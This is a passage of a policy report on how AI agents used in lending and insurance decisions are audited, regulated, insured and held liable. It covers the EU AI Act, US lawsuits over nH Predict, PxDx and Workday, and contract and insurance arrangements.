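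The deployer performs the fundamental-rights impact assessment before first using the system. In the assessment, the deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and how it will handle complaints. It then sends the results to the authority that enforces the Act, which for a bank is normally its financial supervisor. A lender could use the assessment to consider how its agent might delay applicants or ask them for unnecessary documents, as well as refuse them.

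Neither assessment has to be repeated after every change. The provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. A change the provider planned for in the original assessment may not count. The deployer has to update its own assessment when the facts in it are out of date. Unless supervisors also look at samples of cases, they could have two complete documents that no longer match how the agent behaves.

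### Secrecy and the suit for WISeR records

Trade secrets are a weaker obstacle for regulators than for everyone else. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand a system's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks have proved insufficient. They must keep what they learn confidential.

Vendors have some reason to doubt that regulators can keep sensitive material secure. In June 2026, hackers took data from the computer systems of the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) and published it (Hemenway, 2026, *NAIC Says Data Taken in Hack Has Been Published Online*). Regulators could reduce the risk by inspecting sensitive material on the vendor's premises instead of keeping copies.

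Patients and researchers have far less access. On 25 March 2026, EFF sued CMS under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the WISeR trial's vendor contracts, any tests for accuracy, bias or invented facts, and any audits of the programme (EFF, 2026).

EFF published the first records on 8 September, including contracts, status reports and complaints from doctors. The records showed that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days. EFF wrote that important questions about the vendors' AI systems remained.

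According to *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026), the latest release came on 27 October and contained more than 800 further pages. It included CMS's warning letters to vendors, which Hanson describes. The public therefore saw the letters at least seven months after CMS sent them.

The agency did question its vendors, but outsiders had to sue to find out what it had learned. The Act exempts confidential business information, and it covers only federal agencies, so patients in a private insurer's plan can't use this route. A public programme could avoid the dispute by writing contracts that require vendors to publish accuracy tests before launch and after every major change.

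### Who pays the auditor, and who has the skills

If a deployer hires its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy. The deployer can also limit the audit to tests it expects to pass, such as a comparison of approval rates across groups.

A regulator could instead choose the auditor, set the questions and make the deployer pay. It should also bar the auditor from selling other services to the same deployer. This doesn't solve the shortage of people who understand agents as well as underwriting or medical review. Quick and colleagues list stronger technical expertise among government's main needs. The 12 states in the insurance pilot met almost every week to compare their experiences, which is a sensible way to share scarce skills.

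Regulators may also use AI themselves. The FCA is exploring agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it processes a billion rows of data a day, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). That work concerns market abuse rather than refused loans. In the US, a group of state insurance regulators met in May to share lessons on using AI in their own departments.

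Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, expects examiners to request transcripts of calls and run them through AI to look for misconduct. The same method could let an insurance examiner screen 10,000 denials instead of reading 120. But if the examiner's model misapplies a rule in the same way as the insurer, it will miss the resulting wrongful denials. Examiners should therefore read some of the files that their software did not flag.

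### Are audits, incident reports and licences worth the cost?

An independent audit costs small firms much more per applicant than it costs large ones. Suppose a full audit of a lending agent costs $150,000. A bank with a million applications a year would pay 15 cents per application, while a credit union with 3,000 would pay $50. The credit union might give up the agent, or buy one from whichever large vendor already had an audit.

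Small lenders could manage the cost of an audit by sharing it. If 100 of them use the same vendor's agent and split the cost of one audit, each pays $1,500, or 50 cents an application for the credit union. The shared audit can't show how the agent behaves with each lender's own rules, so every lender would still need to check some of its own files. At 20 minutes each, 100 files would take about 33 hours.

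Incident reporting should cost less than inspections or audits, because a deployer files a report only when something goes wrong. Insurers could also learn from these reports about faults that others have found in the same vendor's agent. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For less serious faults, regulators would need a clear threshold, such as the same mistake affecting ten or more applicants, or they would receive either thousands of trivial reports or none.

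The main obstacle to disclosure is that a report can become evidence in a lawsuit. In November 2026, officials on President Trump's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). A limited version could work, in which a prompt report reduces the regulator's penalty but applicants can still claim for their losses. Without that limit, people harmed by the agent would lose compensation because the deployer had reported the harm.

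Licensing vendors is currently the hardest of these proposals to justify. It would let a regulator exclude a bad vendor before anyone is harmed, but the regulator would have to know how to judge agents in advance, and small vendors might need approval from dozens of states. According to NOLHGA (2025), the US insurance commissioners considered both licensing and simple registration. They then drafted a registration scheme. One comment letter published by NAIC (2026) proposed a lighter scheme that would identify vendors who follow certain best practices and leave insurers accountable for compliance.

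Registration is the better choice if it includes access to the system and notice of material changes, because examiners can then find the vendor and see what has changed. It should also cover vendors of prior-authorisation agents. A small vendor could submit one filing for every state to use, which would remove most of the duplication the industry complains about.

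## Deciding who is liable for a wrong or unfair decision

Inspections and audits can make a deployer change its agent, but they rarely compensate people the agent has already harmed. Two invented US cases illustrate such harm. In the first, an insurer again denies the $900 knee scan because its agent missed a physiotherapist's letter, but this time the delay permanently damages the patient's knee. In the second, a lender's agent repeatedly asks a borrower to explain deposits from relatives with Arabic names, but asks nothing about similar deposits from people with English names. It then proposes refusing her application because she missed one message.

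The main lawsuits concern older software, and none of those described below has reached a verdict. The evidence on insuring agents comes from simulated losses and records of coding work.

### Five parties who could answer

The table applies US law, except in the last row.

| Who | What the patient must prove | What the borrower must prove | What they could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The plan covered the scan, or promised that a clinician would decide | The lender treated her worse because of her national origin | Patient: the benefit, and sometimes more. Borrower: her losses, punitive damages and legal fees |
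| Vendor | It owed her a duty of care and built or ran the agent carelessly | It regularly takes part in credit decisions, and discriminated | Much the same, if the court accepts that the vendor owed her anything |
| Model's developer | A flaw in the model itself caused the injury | The same, though courts rarely award purely financial losses on this ground | Patient: losses from the injury. Borrower: probably nothing |
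| Reviewer who signed | A competent clinician would have found the letter | The underwriter personally discriminated | Damages, which the employer would usually pay |
| Senior manager (Britain) | Nothing, because only a regulator can bring the case | Nothing, for the same reason | Nothing directly |

The deployer is the easiest party to sue, because it dealt with the applicant and made the decision. The borrower would rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Her best evidence would be a rerun of her file with only the relatives' names changed. She can get that only if the lender kept the record and a court orders the lender to cooperate.

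Her losses may be small. If she borrowed $9,000 elsewhere for three years at 18% interest instead of 10%, she paid about $1,260 more. The Act also allows up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case, plus legal fees, which make the case worth a lawyer's time. In a class action, punitive damages can't exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A large lender that unfairly refused 10,000 people might therefore owe each of them only $50 in punitive damages.

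The model's developer is the hardest to hold liable, because the patient would have to show that the model was at fault, rather than the vendor's instructions or the insurer's failure to connect the physiotherapists' system. That failure seems the more likely cause.

Suing the reviewer is also difficult, since US courts disagree about whether a doctor who reviews a file for an insurer owes the patient a duty of care. It may be unfair to make the main defendant a nurse or doctor who had four minutes and a misleading summary, since she did not design the process and the people who did could then avoid responsibility.

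Under Britain's rules for senior managers at banks, insurers and other financial firms, a regulator can fine or ban a manager if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The agent's test results, the limits placed on it and any ignored alarms would be relevant evidence. A fine doesn't compensate the borrower, but the regulator can separately order the firm to pay redress. US bank regulators can also fine or remove individuals, but the US has no equivalent general duty for managers.

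### What federal law leaves a patient

What the patient can recover depends heavily on how she got her insurance. If she bought her own policy, many states let her sue the insurer for bad faith, and she could recover compensation for her knee and punitive damages.

If she has cover through a private employer, ERISA generally replaces those state claims, even when the employer buys the cover from a state-regulated insurer. She can sue for the $900 benefit, and the court may award legal fees, but she can't recover lost wages, damages for the injury or punitive damages. Many plans give their administrator discretion to interpret the terms, and a court will then reverse a denial only if it was unreasonable. The same mistake by the same agent could therefore cost an insurer $900 in one case and hundreds of thousands of dollars in another.

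A patient with a Medicare Advantage plan normally has to finish every stage of the appeals process before she can sue, a requirement called exhaustion. Federal Medicare standards also override most state-law claims about how these plans decide coverage.

### UnitedHealth, Humana and nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). His estate and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023.

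The case concerns nH Predict, a model from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing her with similar past patients. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement and threatened to fire staff who deviated from them. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, replies that the tool only supports care and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, as ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports.

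*Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) dismissed five of the families' seven claims. Judge John Tunheim held that Medicare law already regulates how plans decide coverage, so a court can't use state law to judge whether UnitedHealth's method was reasonable. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because they rest on UnitedHealth's own documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The court can compare that promise with what the company did without setting its own standard.

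None of the families had finished the appeals process. Judge Tunheim excused them because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got near the final stage. At this point in a case, a judge has to assume that such allegations are true.

So far, the families have proved very little. The widely quoted "90% error rate" is the share of appealed denials that patients won. Potter notes that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Given those figures, anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98% of all denials could have been wrong. The Senate's finding that denials doubled is better documented, but it doesn't establish the cause.

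The evidence that could settle the matter is in UnitedHealth's files. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to disclose:

- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they meant it to replace physicians' decisions;
- the savings that UnitedHealth expected on this kind of care when it bought naviHealth;
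- pay, performance and disciplinary records for the staff who recommended how much care patients should get;
- the work of its internal AI review board, and the members' names;
- documents from government investigations of its use of AI in these decisions.

Some of the material goes back to January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealth says it began using the tool, so that the families can compare its practices before and after. The company doesn't have to disclose the model's source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind it, because the court didn't consider them relevant to a claim that it broke a promise about who decides. Patients suing over an agent would probably seek similar evidence, plus the case record.

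Even if the families win, the compensation may not match the harm. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) proposes to measure compensation by how much members overpaid for a plan that promised decisions by clinicians, or alternatively by the losses the broken promise caused. Under the first measure, a member who paid $30 a month for a plan worth 10% less than promised would get $36 for a year, whether or not the company had ever denied her care.

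UnitedHealth wants to block the first measure with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would change a price a regulator has approved. The families object that the doctrine shouldn't protect a practice the company never disclosed to the regulator. On 1 September 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence and gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The court has not decided whether the defence is valid.

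Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, says she received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after she had won an appeal. The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) let more claims proceed than the Minnesota court had. Besides the two contract claims, patients can pursue Humana for fraud, because it allegedly hid its use of the model, and for unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping money they paid). The court reasoned that most of these claims attack the process rather than any single denial. Its *Order* (2026) gave the patients until 15 October to ask to sue as a class and set an April 2027 deadline for the last written argument on that request.

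If an insurer rewrites its plan documents to say that software helps make decisions, later patients may lose the contract claim used in both cases. Federal rules would still require a health professional to review medical denials, but these two rulings leave little room for patients to enforce such rules through state law.

### Proving that the software was involved

The lawsuit over Cigna's 1.2-second reviews mostly concerns employer plans. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, issued by the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in March 2025, considered the claims of six patients. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three of them could not challenge the PxDx system, because a Cigna medical officer swore that it had not been used on their claims and they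 had no evidence to the contrary.

All six plaintiffs lost their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*. The other three could still argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in plan members' interests and had competed unfairly. These claims survived because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

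Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026, two named patients remained in the case, and they and Cigna had filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking the court for more time.

Patients usually can't tell from a denial letter which software the insurer used, so they may sue over the wrong tool or not sue at all. Agents could make the software harder to identify, because several may work on one case. If the letter had to disclose what each agent did, patients wouldn't need a lawsuit to find out.

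### When the vendor counts as the decision-maker

An applicant may also want to sue the vendor, especially if the same agent refused her at several lenders. The leading case on this comes from hiring. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability.

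Workday argued that it couldn't be liable under employment discrimination law because it was not the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. Employers had allegedly handed it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. The judge contrasted Workday's role with that of a spreadsheet, which can filter applicants but takes no part in choosing them.

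In May 2025, the judge allowed the age discrimination claims against Workday to go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the tools discriminated or whether Workday was responsible.

The decision doesn't bind courts in credit cases, but a borrower may not need it, because Regulation B defines a creditor to include anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business. A vendor whose agent routinely recommends refusals seems to fit that definition, while one that only sells software for reading payslips probably doesn't. In employer health plans, a company that exercises discretion over claims can also owe duties directly to the members. Vendors can reduce this exposure by leaving the judgement to the deployer's staff, if the staff actually exercise it.

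### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The person harmed must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of the technology.

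A vendor would normally count as the manufacturer of its agent, and the model's developer could be liable as a component manufacturer. A lender or insurer would be liable as a manufacturer only if it built the agent or substantially modified it. An agent already in use stays under the old rules, though a major update could bring it under the new ones.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the person didn't use for work. A patient whose knee got worse might have a claim against the vendor, but she would have to show that the agent, rather than the insurer's own choices, caused the injury. The borrower who paid €1,200 in extra interest would have no claim, because the directive excludes purely financial loss. Discrimination alone does not qualify either.

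A second directive, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 for fault-based claims, would have helped her more. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a causal link between certain breaches of duty and the AI's output. These rules could have applied to discrimination and financial loss wherever national law compensated them. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

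The borrower can still claim compensation under the GDPR for financial and non-financial damage caused by a breach, such as an automated refusal with no valid exception. She has to prove the breach, the damage and the link between them, and the company then has to show that it was in no way responsible. EU equality law also prohibits discrimination by race or sex in access to services. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must prove that there was none.

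### Testing the proposals for new rules

Many proposals start with agency law, under which a company answers for what its representatives do within their authority. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own words, and ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$800, including fees, for wrong advice about a discount. Likewise, a lender should not be able to blame its AI agent for a refusal. But agency law assumes that the representative can also be sued, and an AI agent has no legal personality or money. Agency law also raises the question of whether the agent exceeded its authority. The deployer sets the agent's permissions, so it should bear the loss if they turn out to be too wide.

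Others would apply the standard used for people. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott has proposed that when a computer replaces a person, it should be judged by whether a reasonable person would have caused the same harm. Courts would not have to understand the model to apply this test. It works well for the patient, because a competent nurse would have looked for the physiotherapist's letter, but less well for the borrower, because one request to explain a deposit can look reasonable until someone compares it with thousands of other files.

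Strict liability would make the deployer pay for a wrong denial even if nobody had been careless. The European Parliament proposed a version of this for operators of high-risk AI in 2020. The deployer chooses the agent, saves money by using it and holds the evidence, so there is a good case for making it pay. The rule also needs a definition of a wrong decision. A court can check an insurer's denial against its promise to pay for covered care. Lenders have made no such promise to new applicants, so their strict liability should probably be limited to breaches of law, factual errors and failures to apply their own criteria.

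The rule would change an insurer's behaviour only if enough patients claimed. In the earlier example of 1,500 monthly denials, slower human review cost nearly $1,600 for each extra wrong denial it prevented, plus $900 for the scan. If the insurer owed each wrongly denied patient $900 for the scan and $5,000 for the harm, slower review would save it money only when at least 42% of those patients claimed. If only 11.5% claimed, which is the rate at which Medicare Advantage members appeal, payments for harm would have to average about $21,000 for slower review to save money. Strict liability therefore works best when the insurer must also search for similar cases and pay patients who never complained.

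Shared liability would let an applicant recover her full losses from any company that contributed to the harm, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. The GDPR already applies this rule to companies responsible for the same damage. The applicant would not have to work out which company wrote the instruction that harmed her. The usual objection is that a rich company may have to pay for a poor one's mistakes. It would be unreasonable to make a model's developer liable for every loan decision its customers automate, but fair to hold a vendor liable when its agent took part in the decision.

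The best combination would make the deployer liable to the applicant first, with the vendor jointly liable if its agent shaped the outcome. The developer would be liable only if the model itself was defective. Strict liability suits wrong denials of promised care. The human standard is a useful fallback where the deployer promised nothing.

### Pricing and insuring the risk

Some scholars would also require vendors to carry liability insurance, as drivers must, so that victims are paid even if a small vendor goes bankrupt. Insurers would then have to price a risk with almost no history of claims.

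Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing it from records of what agents do. Their method scores each action by how irreversible it is, how much it could damage, how uncertain it is, when it occurs and how clearly the agent caused it. It then combines the scores with the customer's exposure to estimate the insured loss:

*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × the expected value of min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*).

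Here *p* is the chance of a claim, *v* a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss, and *ρ* the share the customer bears. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* the deductible and *C* the policy limit. Suppose a lender's agent has a 2% chance of causing a $30,000 loss, *v* is 0.8, the lender bears 10%, the deductible is $5,000 and the limit is $20,000. The expected payout is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $20,000, or $288.

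In a simulated set of customers, charging every user of a product the same price produced an average pricing error of $17,700 per case, and this method cut it to $569. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. On 1,000 real records of coding agents, using the scores to stop or review risky actions reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

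These results are weaker than they look, because the losses came from rules that Xu and colleagues wrote, not from actual claims. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels that the rules produced, which shows that the rules are plausible. The risk score was a modest predictor of failure. In 5,000 coding runs, it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

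The method could also miss the mistake that harmed the patient. It assumes that an action which only reads data can't cause an insured loss, but her agent caused harm by reading too little. An insurer of authorisation agents would need to score the records an agent left unopened, and to count the patient's losses as well as the deployer's.

Xu and colleagues argue that only an agent with a defined role and limited permissions can be priced this way, because an unrestricted one produces too few comparable cases. They also warn that pooling can't remove the risk of a fault that hits every customer at once. Suppose a vendor's bad update raises each lender's losses from $10,000 to $500,000 in one year out of 50. Each lender's losses average $19,800 a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes every lender about 25 times that. Signing up more of the vendor's customers wouldn't help, so the insurer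 would need payout limits, insurance of its own or a public fund.

Some insurers have decided not to cover this risk. Since January 2026, they have been able to add the data company Verisk's standard exclusions for generative AI to US general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover managers' liability and professional mistakes. Berkley's exclusion matters more here because a wrongful refusal is usually a professional mistake rather than an accident. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors. A deployer should check its cover before launch. A law that required insurance would have to restrict these exclusions, because insurers could otherwise exclude the claims it was meant to cover.

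### How contracts move the loss

Vendor contracts often exclude indirect losses and cap the vendor's liability at the past year's fees. Suppose a lender pays $6.47 a case for 40,000 cases a year, or $258,800, and a fault in the agent costs 400 borrowers $5,000 each, or $2 million in total. If the cap applies, the vendor pays at most $258,800 and the lender bears at least $1.74 million.

A lender can negotiate a higher cap on the vendor's liability, or an indemnity, which is a promise by the vendor to cover claims against the lender. Some vendors instead ask the lender to cover claims against them. That can make sense if the lender wrote the criteria, but it gives the vendor less reason to fix its own mistakes. A sensible contract would make each company pay for mistakes in what it controls and give the lender the records it needs to prove which company was at fault.

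None of this should reduce what the borrower can claim. She didn't sign the contract, choose the vendor or get a discount for accepting the cap. The new Product Liability Directive expressly stops companies from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to the person harmed, and US lenders can't avoid the Equal Credit Opportunity Act by outsourcing the decision.

Contracts can hurt an applicant indirectly. If a court holds only the vendor liable and the vendor has neither money nor insurance, she gets nothing. An arbitration clause in the application form may also stop her from joining a class action. Regulators could require the deployer to pay valid claims within a fixed period and recover the money from the vendor afterwards. A lender that doubted whether its vendor could repay it would then have a reason to ask for proof of insurance before signing.
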